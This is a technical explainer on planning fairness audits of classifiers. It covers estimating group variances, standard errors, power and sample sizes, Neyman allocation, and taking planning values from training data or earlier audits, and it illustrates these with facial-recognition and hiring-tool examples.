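# Pilot studies for fairness audits: estimating group variances and avoiding bias when data collection adapts to the pilot

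## What a fairness audit estimates and why group variances matter

A fairness audit estimates how much a model's performance or decisions differ between groups of people. The model is usually a classifier, a program that uses facts about a person to give one of two answers, such as whether they are likely to reoffend or whether their income is above $50,000. Auditors gather cases from each group, run them through the model and compare the results. They have audited models used in criminal justice, lending, hiring, advertising and medicine. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) credit some of these audits with getting products rolled back.

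Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe a well-known case in which an algorithm helped guide treatment for millions of US patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's healthcare costs and used the prediction as a measure of need. Black patients had worse access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients, and the algorithm selected too few of them for extra help.

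Auditors can almost never test a model on everyone it will be used on. They work from a sample, so the difference in performance they report between groups is an estimate. Its error depends on how many people they sample from each group and how much the model's performance varies within each group. Nobody knows this variability, called the group variance, when the audit begins, so a good part of planning an audit is getting a usable estimate of it.

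### Who runs audits, and what data they get

A developer can audit its own model or hire a contractor to do it. Outsiders with no tie to the developer also run audits, and Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, call these third-party audits. The outsider may be a regulator, a journalist, an academic or a group of users. Some audits have legal force behind them. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). (How much the rule bites is another matter: the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.)

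Developers hold the training data and usually a labelled test set, meaning cases for which they know the right answer. Outsiders often have only query access, which lets them submit an input and see the output, and sometimes they have less. In one case that Zaccour and colleagues collect, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm in 2021 using only tables of counts. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit, could not query the family-allowance fraud detector it audited in 2023, so it built a replica.

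Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, citing trade secrets and privacy, but a fairness audit may gain less from that access than from more queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and then had a neural network estimate, from between 4 and 100 queries, how far apart each classifier's average predictions were for two groups. Giving the network the classifier's internal layers cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Giving it more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the network was large enough to use them. These were toy classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers will not carry over to a real system. The reason for the result should, because an auditor can estimate a difference between two average outputs from the outputs alone, given enough of them.

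Although the model is often easy to query, labels are often slow to collect, because the auditor needs the truth about a person to know whether the model got that person wrong. Gao and Gronsbell report that crowdworkers can label everyday photographs at two per second, while a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes and a hospital discharge summary takes up to 10 minutes, often with several clinicians who have to agree.

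Small groups make this worse. In the US census data that Singh and colleagues use as their example, 2,562 of 38,869 people are Black or African American, about 7%. An auditor labelling people from that dataset at random would have to label roughly 1,500 to reach 100 from this group. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) cites an education study with 831 white students and four Native American students. Recruiting can be harder still, for reasons the paper lists: distrust of institutions with a record of exploitation, poverty and poor transport. The paper also points out that collecting more data about a marginalised group exposes it to more surveillance, so sampling more of its members has a drawback.

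### Performance metrics and disparity

The common metrics for a classifier with two possible answers are all ratios of four counts, which form a table called the confusion matrix. Suppose that in a sample of 100 people from one group, 40 earn more than $50,000. The model correctly predicts a high income for 30 of the 40 (true positives) and misses the other 10 (false negatives). Of the 60 lower earners, it wrongly predicts a high income for 12 (false positives) and gets the other 48 right (true negatives).

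| Metric | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive | positive predictions out of everyone | 42/100 = 0.42 |
| True positive rate | true positives out of all who are really positive | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | false positives out of all who are really negative | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| Precision | true positives out of all positive predictions | 30/42 = 0.71 |
| Accuracy | correct predictions out of everyone | 78/100 = 0.78 |

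The metrics have different denominators, which affects how precisely each can be estimated. A sample of 100 people gives 100 observations for accuracy but only 40 for the true positive rate. The share predicted positive is the only metric in the table that needs no labels, which explains much of its popularity. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to audit language models because it can be estimated from question-and-answer pairs alone, and New York's hiring audits use selection or scoring rates. However, the share predicted positive does not measure whether the predictions were right.

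A disparity is the difference between two groups in the metric the auditor has chosen, U = M₁ − M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the metric's values in groups 1 and 2. In the income model that Singh and colleagues trained, the true positive rate was 0.79 for white people and 0.68 for Black people, a disparity of 0.11. The shares predicted positive were 0.44 and 0.35, a disparity of 0.09. One model can therefore have several disparities, each with its own variances, so an auditor has to choose a metric before planning the audit. New York's rules call for the ratio of the two rates, but the difference is easier to handle statistically.

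### Sampling error and the standard error

Auditors usually collect the data by stratified random sampling. They choose a sample size for each group and draw that many people from it at random, independently of the other groups. This guarantees a reasonable number of people from a small group, which a simple random sample of the whole population would not.

Random samples still differ from the population they come from, and the resulting gap between the estimate and the true value is sampling error. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a classifier with the same error rate in two groups, so any disparity they measured was due to chance. With 10 people in the smaller group and 990 in the larger, the middle 90% of the simulated audits gave disparities in the false positive rate from −0.115 to 0.188, so an auditor who ran only one could have wrongly concluded that the model favoured either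 group.

The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. The glossary of *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) defines it as how much an estimate "would vary if you repeated the same audit on new samples". If group g has variance σ_g² and the audit samples n_g people from it, the variance of the estimated metric is σ_g²/n_g. The standard error is the square root of that, σ_g/√n_g, where σ_g is the group standard deviation. For accuracy, the group variance is M_g(1 − M_g), which is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

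Auditors sample the two groups independently, so the variances of the two estimates add:

standard error of U = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Suppose the model is right for 90% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, and the auditor labels 100 people from each. The group variances are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing by √100 gives standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04 for the two accuracies. The standard error of the disparity is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

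The true disparity is 0.10, only two standard errors from zero. If the auditor repeated the study many times, about 95% of the estimates would fall between 0.00 and 0.20. Even though the model makes mistakes twice as often in one group as in the other, 200 labels give only an imprecise estimate of the disparity. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people, or 400 per group.

Zaccour and colleagues report worse results from a simulation using a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. The true disparity in the share predicted positive was 7 percentage points, but the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. By the formula above, sampling error alone should cause this error in fewer than 2% of samples of 1,000. The simulation also retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data, which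 probably explains much of the rest.

The formula also shows why the variance in each group matters separately. For example, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated police face-matching software for the UK Home Office. At one setting of the software, searches for people who were not in the database still returned a match 9.9% of the time for Black women (standard error 2.6 points) and 0.4% of the time for Black men (standard error 0.3 points). The groups were similar in size, with 60 women and 51 men, but these figures imply that the standard deviation for the women was about nine times that for the men. The women's estimate therefore accounted for nearly 99% of the variance of the disparity. Doubling the number of women would have reduced the standard error of the disparity from 2.6 points to about 1.9, while doubling the number of men would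 have left it at 2.6.

### Bias, Type I error and power

Sampling error pushes some estimates up and others down, so it averages out over many repetitions, but bias remains. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate's average over repeated studies and the true value. If the people who agree to take part in an audit are mostly people the model handles well, and this is truer in one group than in the other, the estimated disparity will be off in the same direction every time, and recruiting more volunteers of the same kind will not help. New York's law on "bias audits" and much of machine learning use the word to mean unfairness. The statistical sense is narrower and applies to the estimate, whether or not the model is fair.

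Many audits end in a hypothesis test. In the version that Singh and colleagues set out for external auditors, the starting assumption is that the disparity is no larger than some tolerated level, which may be zero. The auditor rejects this assumption if the estimated disparity exceeds that level by enough standard errors. A Type I error is declaring a disparity beyond the tolerated level when there is none, and auditors conventionally limit its probability to 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a disparity of a stated size when it exists, and the customary target is 80%.

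The worked example falls well short. The true disparity is two standard errors and the cutoff is 1.96, so the test detects the disparity about 52% of the time. With 400 people per group, it would do so about 98% of the time.

Low statistical power is harmful when people treat a non-significant difference as evidence that a system is fair. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found true positive rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for White men at an operational setting, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three people in the test group of 401 triggered a false alert, too few to compare groups. The laboratory judged the system equitable at that setting. Its criteria do not count a non-significant difference against the system, so a smaller study, with less power, would have made it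 easier to pass. It seems better to treat a group as unresolved when the sample cannot establish a disparity, and to publish the group's size and a power analysis with the result, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes. New York's agency has set no requirement for statistical significance and leaves the judgement to the auditor.

### Planning an audit before the variances are known

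To get decent power, an auditor has to decide before collecting data how many people to sample and how to divide them between the groups. Both decisions depend on the group variances. But the variance of accuracy is M_g(1 − M_g), where M_g is the model's accuracy in group g, which the audit is meant to estimate. The other metrics have the same problem, and some involve an extra unknown. For example, the variance for the true positive rate also depends on the share of the group that is actually positive.

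In practice, planners guess the group variances. The National Physical Laboratory explains its 401 participants by saying that fewer would have reduced the power to find differences "at anticipated accuracy levels". London's Metropolitan Police had assembled that dataset in 2022 to test another company's algorithm, and the laboratory has since reused it for different software, which has its own accuracy levels. A wrong guess can cause a small error or a large one. In the worked example, an auditor who assumed 90% accuracy in both groups when computing the variances would expect a standard error of 0.042 and get 0.05, which is tolerable. An auditor who assumed that Black women and Black men had similar variances in the face-matching test would have been wrong about the standard deviations by a factor of nine.

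Singh and colleagues name three sources for a better guess: the model's training data, earlier audits of the same model, and a pilot, which is a small first wave of data that the auditor collects before designing the main study. Outsiders rarely have the training data, and a new model has no earlier audits, so an outside auditor of a new model usually has to rely on a pilot.

A two-wave audit begins with a pilot, in which the auditor draws a few people at random from each group, obtains their labels, and estimates the metric and its variance in each group. The auditor uses these estimates to set the size of the main study and its split among the groups, typically sampling more people from the group with the larger standard deviation. (Sampling in proportion to the true standard deviations is called Neyman allocation.) The auditor then runs the main study and estimates the disparity from it,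 with or without the pilot data. Because the main study's design depends on the pilot estimates, it also depends on their sampling error. Singh and colleagues warn that adapting in this way may bias the estimated disparity, and they advise pooling the estimates from the two waves to avoid this.

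## Calculating the sample size and dividing it between groups

Singh and colleagues work out what sample size an audit of two groups needs and how to divide it between them, treating the group variances as known. A real auditor has to estimate the variances, and how accurate the estimates need to be depends on how the calculation uses them.

### The variance of the estimated disparity

The auditor samples the two groups independently, so the variance is the square of the standard error given earlier:

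variance of the estimated disparity = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

The people within each group must also be independent draws, or σ_g²/n_g will be too small. Wang warns about audits built on templates, where the auditor writes a few prompts and fills in each one with many names or groups. Ten templates filled in 100 ways each do not give 1,000 independent observations, so an auditor who needs 1,000 has to write more templates.

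### The variance of each metric

Accuracy and the share predicted positive are averages of scores that are 1 or 0 for each person. If a share M of the group would score 1, a randomly sampled person's squared distance from the group average M is (1 − M)² with probability M and M² with probability 1 − M. The variance is the average squared distance, M(1 − M)² + (1 − M)M², which simplifies to M(1 − M).

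The true positive rate (TPR) takes more work, because an auditor who samples 100 people does not know how many of them will turn out to be positive. Let T be the share of the group who are true positives and P the share who are really positive, known as the prevalence. Then TPR = T/P, and the auditor estimates it by T̂/P̂, where the hats mark values from the sample. Singh and colleagues use the delta method, which replaces a curved function of the estimates with its tangent at the true values. It is accurate when the sample is large enough to keep the errors small. The slope of T/P is 1/P with respect to T and −T/P² with respect to P, so

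error in the estimated TPR ≈ (T̂ − T)/P − T(P̂ − P)/P² = (T̂ − TPR × P̂)/P

The last expression is an average over the sampled people. Someone who is really negative contributes 0. A positive whom the model finds contributes (1 − TPR)/P, and a positive whom it misses contributes −TPR/P. These contributions average zero across the group, so their variance is their average square:

P × [TPR(1 − TPR)² + (1 − TPR)TPR²]/P² = TPR(1 − TPR)/P

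The numerator is the usual variance of a proportion. It is divided by P because only a fraction P of the sampled people provide information about the true positive rate.

The same argument works for any metric M that is a proportion of the people in some part of the group. If that part makes up a fraction d of the group, the variance is M(1 − M)/d. The last column below applies this formula to the earlier sample of 100 people, in which the model found 30 of the 40 high earners and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 60. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative predictions that are right, here 48 out of 58.

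| Metric | Group variance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive | M(1 − M) | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | M(1 − M) | 0.17 |
| True positive rate | M(1 − M) / prevalence | 0.47 |
| False positive rate | M(1 − M) / (1 − prevalence) | 0.27 |
| Precision | M(1 − M) / share predicted positive | 0.49 |
| Negative predictive value | M(1 − M) / (1 − share predicted positive) | 0.25 |

The tutorial's table differs from the one above in its last two rows. Singh and colleagues put TPR(1 − TPR) in the numerator of the variance of precision, and use the true negative rate in the same way for the variance of NPV. This looks like a copying error, because they derive only the variances of the true positive and true negative rates. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives standard errors that agree with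 the table above.

The slip can greatly change the required sample size. Whittle and colleagues' example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At a low threshold, it flags about 91% of patients and catches 98.8% of those who deteriorate, but only 46.8% of the patients it flags deteriorate. They calculate that 423 patients are enough to estimate precision with a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide (if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value). The tutorial's printed variance would give about 20 patients, because it uses the true positive rate, which has almost no variance when it is so close to 1. For NPV, the slip raises the sample size from 933 patients to about 2,200.

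### From the variances to a sample size

Suppose a diagnostic model looks for a condition that half of group A has but only a fifth of group B. It finds 80% of the cases in A and 70% of those in B, so the disparity in the true positive rate is 0.10. The group variances are

A: 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.32
B: 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.2 = 1.05

and the standard deviations are 0.566 and 1.025. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this disparity, with a 5% risk of a Type I error.

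The test rejects the starting assumption if the estimated disparity lies more than 1.645 standard errors above the tolerated level, U_tol. When the true disparity equals the tolerated level, a normally distributed estimate goes past that cutoff 5% of the time. Now suppose the true disparity is some larger value τ. The estimates then scatter around τ, and 80% of them land above the cutoff if the cutoff is 0.842 standard errors below τ. The distance from U_tol to τ has to cover both stretches:

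τ − U_tol = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error

If the auditor samples n people in total and takes a share p of them from group 1, the squared standard error is V/n, where V = σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / (τ − U_tol)²

With an equal split and a tolerated disparity of zero, V is 0.32/0.5 + 1.05/0.5 = 2.74, and the audit needs about 1,694 people, 847 from each group. Tolerating a disparity of 0.05 would halve the gap in the denominator. Because that gap is squared, the total would quadruple to almost 6,800.

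It is easy to leave out the prevalence by mistake. An auditor who did so, using 0.16 and 0.21 as the group variances, would plan for 458 people and have only a 36% chance of detecting the disparity. That chance depends more on the number of positives than on the number of people. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make this point in *KAISEN* about a synthetic clinical audit, where the number of positives in the smaller group limits what the auditor can detect.

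Singh and colleagues write the formula with 1.96 in place of 1.645. The value 1.96 is the cutoff for a two-sided test, which can detect a disparity in either direction and allows a 2.5% error rate in each. *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (Phaibulpanich, 2026) uses the corresponding formula to plan clinical trials with a two-sided test. But the tutorial's hypothesis is one-sided, so its test has a Type I error rate of 2.5%, not the stated 5%.

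The stricter cutoff raises the first factor in the formula from 6.18 to 7.85, so the audit needs 27% more people. The diagnostic audit would need about 2,151 with an equal split. Some auditors may want the extra protection against a false accusation, and a two-sided test makes sense when either group could be at a disadvantage. But the auditor should plan and test with the same cutoff. A study planned with 1.645 and tested at 1.96 has 70% power, and one planned with 1.96 and tested at 1.645 has 88%.

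### Dividing the sample between the groups

The split enters the formula only through V, so the best split is the p that makes σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p) as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ₁²/p² = σ₂²/(1 − p)²

Taking square roots gives σ₁/p = σ₂/(1 − p), and therefore

p = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)

This is the Neyman allocation. One more person in group g lowers the variance of the disparity by about σ_g²/n_g². If that reduction were larger in one group than in the other, the auditor could gain by moving a place to it, so at the best split the two reductions are equal. Putting this p back into V gives (σ₁ + σ₂)², and the total becomes

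n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ₁ + σ₂)² / (τ − U_tol)²

In the diagnostic audit, group A's share of the sample is 0.566/(0.566 + 1.025), or 36%. The audit needs about 1,564 people, 556 from A and 1,008 from B. An equal split would need 130 more people.

The allocation is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, though Pin, Villar and Rosenberger (2025), in *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses*, also credit a 1923 paper by Tschuprow. They minimize the total sample size while keeping the variance below a fixed limit, rather than minimizing the variance for a fixed total, and arrive at the same split.

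The method extends to more than two groups. An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if the total sample is fixed and the variance is a sum of terms a_j/n_j, the variance is smallest when each n_j is proportional to √a_j. The value of a_j depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. In a survey of a whole population, each group's variance is multiplied by the square of its population share, so the best sample size is proportional to the population share times the standard deviation. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) describes Neyman sampling in this form. For a disparity, a_j does not include the population share, because both groups count equally however small one of them is.

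An auditor who uses the survey version from a textbook will therefore sample far too few people from a small group. Wang gives an example with 40 people from one group and 200 from the other, in which the model selects 30% of the first group and 40% of the second. The standard error of the disparity is 0.080, and about four fifths of the variance comes from the smaller sample. Sampling 120 people from each group would have reduced the standard error to 0.061 with the same total sample size. The Neyman allocation for these rates is 48% and 52%, which would lower the standard error further only in the fifth decimal place.

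With several groups, Singh and colleagues suggest comparing each with a reference group. The variance of the reference group's estimate then counts once in every comparison. If there are four other groups and all the variances are equal, the reference group should be √4 = 2 times as large as each of the others. Five equal samples would need about 11% more people for the same total variance. The auditor can enlarge the reference group by this factor of 2 without knowing any of the variances.

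Labels or recruitment may also cost more in one group. If sampling a person from group g costs c_g and the auditor has a fixed budget, the same method makes n_g proportional to σ_g/√c_g. In the diagnostic audit, if sampling someone from B cost four times as much as sampling someone from A, the best share of the sample for A would rise from 36% to 52%.

Sometimes the auditor cannot find enough people from one group, whatever the budget. Sampling more people from the other group helps only up to a point, because the variance cannot fall below the scarce group's contribution. In the diagnostic audit, if only 500 people from B were available, power would stay below about 70% however many people the auditor sampled from A. Reaching the target power requires at least 650 people from B.

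### Why the census example gives such different totals

Singh and colleagues apply the formula to their income model, comparing white people with Black or African American people. They set the tolerated level to zero and τ to the disparity they measured on the test data. The third column below shows their totals at the Neyman allocation, and the last column shows those totals converted to the one-sided cutoff.

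| Metric | Disparity | People needed, cutoff 1.96 | People needed, cutoff 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted positive | 0.09 | 855 | about 670 |
| True positive rate | 0.11 | 1,379 | about 1,090 |
| True negative rate | 0.03 | 6,540 | about 5,150 |
| Precision | 0.06 | 4,364 | about 3,440 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.003 | 846,671 | about 667,000 |

For the share predicted positive (the tutorial's "demographic parity"), the two rates are 0.348 and 0.440, so the group variances are 0.227 and 0.246. The square of the summed standard deviations is about 0.95. Working backwards from the other totals, the same quantity is a little over 2 for the true positive rate and about 1 for NPV, but these figures are approximate because the published disparities are heavily rounded.

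The true positive rate therefore has more than twice the variance of the share predicted positive, mainly because only the high earners count towards it. Its disparity is slightly larger, which brings the ratio of the two totals down to 1.6. The NPV total has a different cause. Its variance is about the same as that of the share predicted positive, but its disparity is about 31 times smaller, and 31² is 961. (Singh and colleagues may have used their misprinted variances for precision and NPV. If so, those two totals are off, but with a disparity of 0.003 the NPV total would be enormous anyway.)

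Auditors should not treat the NPV total as a target. It is 22 times the number of people in the dataset, and few audits would have reason to care about a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The total is so large because τ is set to the disparity the model happened to show. Singh and colleagues set τ this way only for illustration, and elsewhere advise choosing it from prior knowledge of the model. It seems better still to choose the smallest disparity that would matter to the people affected. With τ at 0.05 for every metric, the NPV audit would need about 3,000 people at the tutorial's cutoff, roughly the same as the audit of the share predicted positive.

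### When knowing the variances improves the split

With an equal split, V is 2(σ₁² + σ₂²). Subtracting the Neyman minimum, (σ₁ + σ₂)², leaves (σ₁ − σ₂)², so the excess variance of an equal split as a fraction of the minimum is

(σ₁ − σ₂)² / (σ₁ + σ₂)²

The sample size is proportional to V, so this is also the fraction of extra people the audit needs. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) derives the same expression for experiments with a treatment and a control group. The expression depends only on the ratio of the standard deviations.

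| Larger standard deviation ÷ smaller | Neyman share for the more variable group | Extra people with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (census, share predicted positive) | 51% | 0.04% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 4% |
| 1.8 (diagnostic audit) | 64% | 8% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 83% | 44% |

The excess is at most 100%, and it reaches that only if one group has no variance. Even knowing the variances exactly can therefore at most halve the sample. In the census example, it would save less than one person out of 855.

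Large ratios are rare for simple proportions such as accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time for a group, that group's standard deviation is 0.4. The highest possible is 0.5, which occurs at 50%. As long as both groups' rates lie between 20% and 80%, an equal split needs at most 1.2% more people than the best split. Between 10% and 90%, it needs at most about 6% more. The ratio can get much larger when one group's rate is close to 0 or 1, as it was for Black men in the face-matching test.

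Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2011), in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?*, argue that the Neyman allocation is often the wrong target for a test comparing two simple proportions. Larger studies can detect smaller gaps between the two rates, and as the gap shrinks, the groups' variances converge and the best split approaches one half. If the gap is instead held fixed, they argue, the probability of missing it in a large study becomes smaller than the error in the normal approximation that the usual case for Neyman relies on. For rates of 0.7 and 0.9, a more exact calculation puts 53.5% of the sample in the more variable group, compared with 60.4% under the Neyman allocation. The Neyman allocation still minimises the variance of the estimated disparity, which matters to an auditor who wants to report its size. But they found only small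 differences in power, so an equal split is a sensible default for accuracy or the share predicted positive.

Their argument does not apply to the true positive rate, because a difference in prevalence can make the variances differ even when the rates are equal. If the diagnostic model found the same share of cases in both groups, the standard deviation in B would still be √(0.5/0.2) = 1.58 times that in A. The Neyman share for A would be 39%, and an equal split would need 5% more people. With equal prevalences and the original rates of 0.80 and 0.70, the excess would be under 0.5%, so most of the possible saving in this audit comes from the difference in prevalence. For the false positive rate, precision and NPV, the share of each group that falls in the metric's denominator has the same effect as prevalence does here.

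An uneven split can also do harm. Yamin shows that if the best share is p* and the auditor uses p, the variance exceeds its minimum by a fraction (p − p*)²/(p(1 − p)). Small errors matter little. If the best share for group A is 36% of the diagnostic sample, putting 40% there adds under 1%. But an auditor who mixed up the groups and put 64% in A would need 35% more people than the minimum, compared with 8% more for an equal split. Small pilots can produce errors like this, so the auditor needs reasonably strong evidence before moving far from an equal split.

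The total sample size is more sensitive to the variances than the split is. If the auditor assumed that group B had the same variance as group A, 0.32, they would calculate a total of 791 people, split equally. The equal split would waste little, but 791 is less than half of the 1,694 people needed with that split, and the audit would have 52% power. Estimating the variances can therefore be worthwhile even when the best split is close to equal.

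## Taking group variances from training data, earlier audits or worst-case bounds

An auditor is unlikely to know the group standard deviations exactly before the audit, as de Vos and colleagues point out, but rough values are enough for planning. If the true variances are 25% above the planned ones, a study designed for 80% power still has 72%. Auditors can sometimes get estimates this accurate from a developer's test results or an earlier audit, before collecting any data. If they find none, they can plan for the largest variance the metric allows.

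### Turning existing results into standard deviations

The auditor can put each group's rate from the source into the variance formulas given earlier. The formula for the true positive rate also uses the group's prevalence, and the formula for precision also uses the share of the group predicted positive. If the source gives a standard error and the number of people in the group, n, the auditor can instead calculate σ = standard error × √n, which works for any metric.

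The auditor also has to check what counts as one observation. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight's live facial recognition, which compares faces on a street camera with a police watchlist, each participant walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory calculated each person's detection rate and averaged these rates within each group. The 86 White men averaged 86.5% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the standard deviation of their individual rates was 2.1 × √86 = 19.5 points.

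Putting 86.5% into √(M(1 − M)) gives a standard deviation of 34 points for a single walk. Dividing by √10 gives 11 points, which would be right only if ten walks by the same man were independent. The variance in the test was more than three times what independence implies, presumably because software that misses a man once is likely to miss him again. An auditor planning one walk per person should use 34 points, and an auditor planning ten should use 19.5.

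### Training data and held-out data

A model usually makes fewer errors on the people in its training data than on new people, because it fits the quirks of that data as well as the patterns that will recur. If the model is right more than half the time, a lower error rate means a lower variance, so a sample size planned from the training data comes out too small.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on its training data and 12% in use. An auditor wants 80% power to detect a 5-point disparity in accuracy, with an equal split and a one-sided 5% test. Using the training error, the variance in each group is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the plan calls for 470 people. The true variance is about 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, which is 2.2 times larger, so the audit needs about 1,045. (The groups cannot both have a 12% error rate if they differ by 5 points, but rates of 9.5% and 14.5% give almost the same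 total.)

With only 470 people, the standard error is about 1.48 (√2.2) times what the auditor planned for. The disparity should have been 2.49 standard errors from zero, but it is only 1.68. The cutoff is 1.645, so power falls from 80% to about 51%.

Training data can also distort the split. A flexible model may memorise a small group's few cases, which makes the training error especially misleading for that group. Suppose the training error is 5% in the large group and 1% in the small one, while the error rates in use are 12% and 17%. An allocation based on the training errors gives the small group 31% of the sample, when the best share is 54%. The resulting variance is 23% above the minimum, whereas an equal split would be within 1% of it.

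Held-out data, which the developer keeps out of training, avoid most of this problem. Singh and colleagues trained their income model on 70% of the census data and took their planning values from the other 30%. That 30% should include about 770 Black or African American people, enough to estimate the share predicted positive with a standard error of 1.7 points. The variance of that prediction, 0.227, is accurate to within about 5%, which is more than accurate enough for planning.

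Held-out results can still be too good if the developer tried many models and kept the one that scored best on the same held-out data. The people in the dataset may also differ from those the model will serve. Prevalence needs particular care because developers sometimes add positive cases to help a model learn a rare condition. In the diagnostic audit described earlier, a fifth of group B has the condition. If the developer's data were half positive in both groups, an auditor who took prevalence from that data and used an equal split would plan for 915 people instead of 1,694 and have 57% power, even with the right true positive rates. It is safer to take prevalence from records of the population the model will serve.

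### Earlier audits

An earlier audit usually tests the model on people it was not trained on, which avoids the optimistic bias of estimates from training data, but the developer may have changed the model since. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. AI News reported that Megvii's Face++ was right for only 65.5% of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three audited companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

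Face++ had the largest fall, from 34.5% to about 4%. That cut the variance for this group from 0.226 to 0.039, so an auditor who planned the second audit from the first would have used a variance nearly six times too large. Overestimating the variance wastes labels but does not reduce power. Results for audited products may also be a poor guide to products that nobody has audited. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on a different set of photographs. Clarifai, the only one without a previous public audit of its gender classifier, had notably larger disparities on that task.

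A change of model can also make the earlier split inefficient. In the UK police face-matching test described earlier, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. With one search per person, these rates give standard deviations of 29.9 and 6.3 points, a ratio of about 4.7. (The ratio of nine given earlier came from the published standard errors.) The government has since procured different software, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that software's test reports settings with no significant demographic variation. An auditor who carried over the ratio of 4.7 would put 83% of the sample into the group of Black women. If the two standard deviations are now equal, that split would need 1.7 times as many people as an equal split for the same precision.

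Even two audits of one supplier's software in the same year can disagree. University of Cambridge researchers field-tested Corsight's software for Essex Police in February 2025, using 188 actors. The National Physical Laboratory ran the software on footage that police had filmed in London and Cardiff in 2022. Both reported results at the force's operating threshold, a match score of 55. The table combines the laboratory's figures with the Cambridge results, which come from Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* for Essex Police (2026) and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

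| | Cambridge field test | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Correctly identified | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black rate minus White rate | about 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Difference by ethnicity statistically significant | yes | no |

A single yes/no identification has a variance of 0.25 at the Cambridge rate and 0.096 at the laboratory rate. If an auditor had used the laboratory rate to plan a field test like Cambridge's, with one walk per person, the variance would have been 2.6 times the planned value and power would have been about 46% instead of 80%.

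The conditions of the two tests probably explain part of the gap. The laboratory's detection rates ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and day of filming. Essex's data ethics committee suggested that the two teams meet to work out why their results differed, according to the *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of the Essex Centre for Data Analytics (ecda). The supplier has since changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), so the audits may not describe the current version.

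Figures from a supplier deserve more suspicion. Jennings also quotes a 2022 US government test, whose results Corsight provided, in which the software identified 99.8% of people. The variance at that rate is 0.002, about 1/125 of the variance in the Cambridge test. The US test may have been accurate for its own cameras and volunteers, but an audit on a British street planned with that variance would have had far too small a sample.

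Labels can change between audits too. An earlier audit of a reoffending model might have counted anyone rearrested within three years, while the new one counts only those rearrested within one year. If this halves the prevalence, it doubles the variance of the true positive rate, even if the rate stays the same. Singh and colleagues warn that the labels an auditor collects may differ from those the developer used. Groups can also change, for example if one audit records "Asian" and the next separates South Asian from East Asian people. *CIFA* (2026), a protocol for auditing face analysis, keeps the same group definitions when the auditor retests a model after a fix.

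Many published audits also leave out information a planner needs. Singh and colleagues observe that well-known audits often report no uncertainty, apparently because their datasets were large, but a large dataset can still contain a very small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, where the point estimate for a small group suggests unfairness but its interval is too wide to support that conclusion. A variance calculated from the same few people is just as unreliable when their rate is near 0 or 1. If an audit reports 95% accuracy for a group without giving the group's size, the planner cannot tell whether the figure came from 19 people out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000.

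### Worst-case bounds

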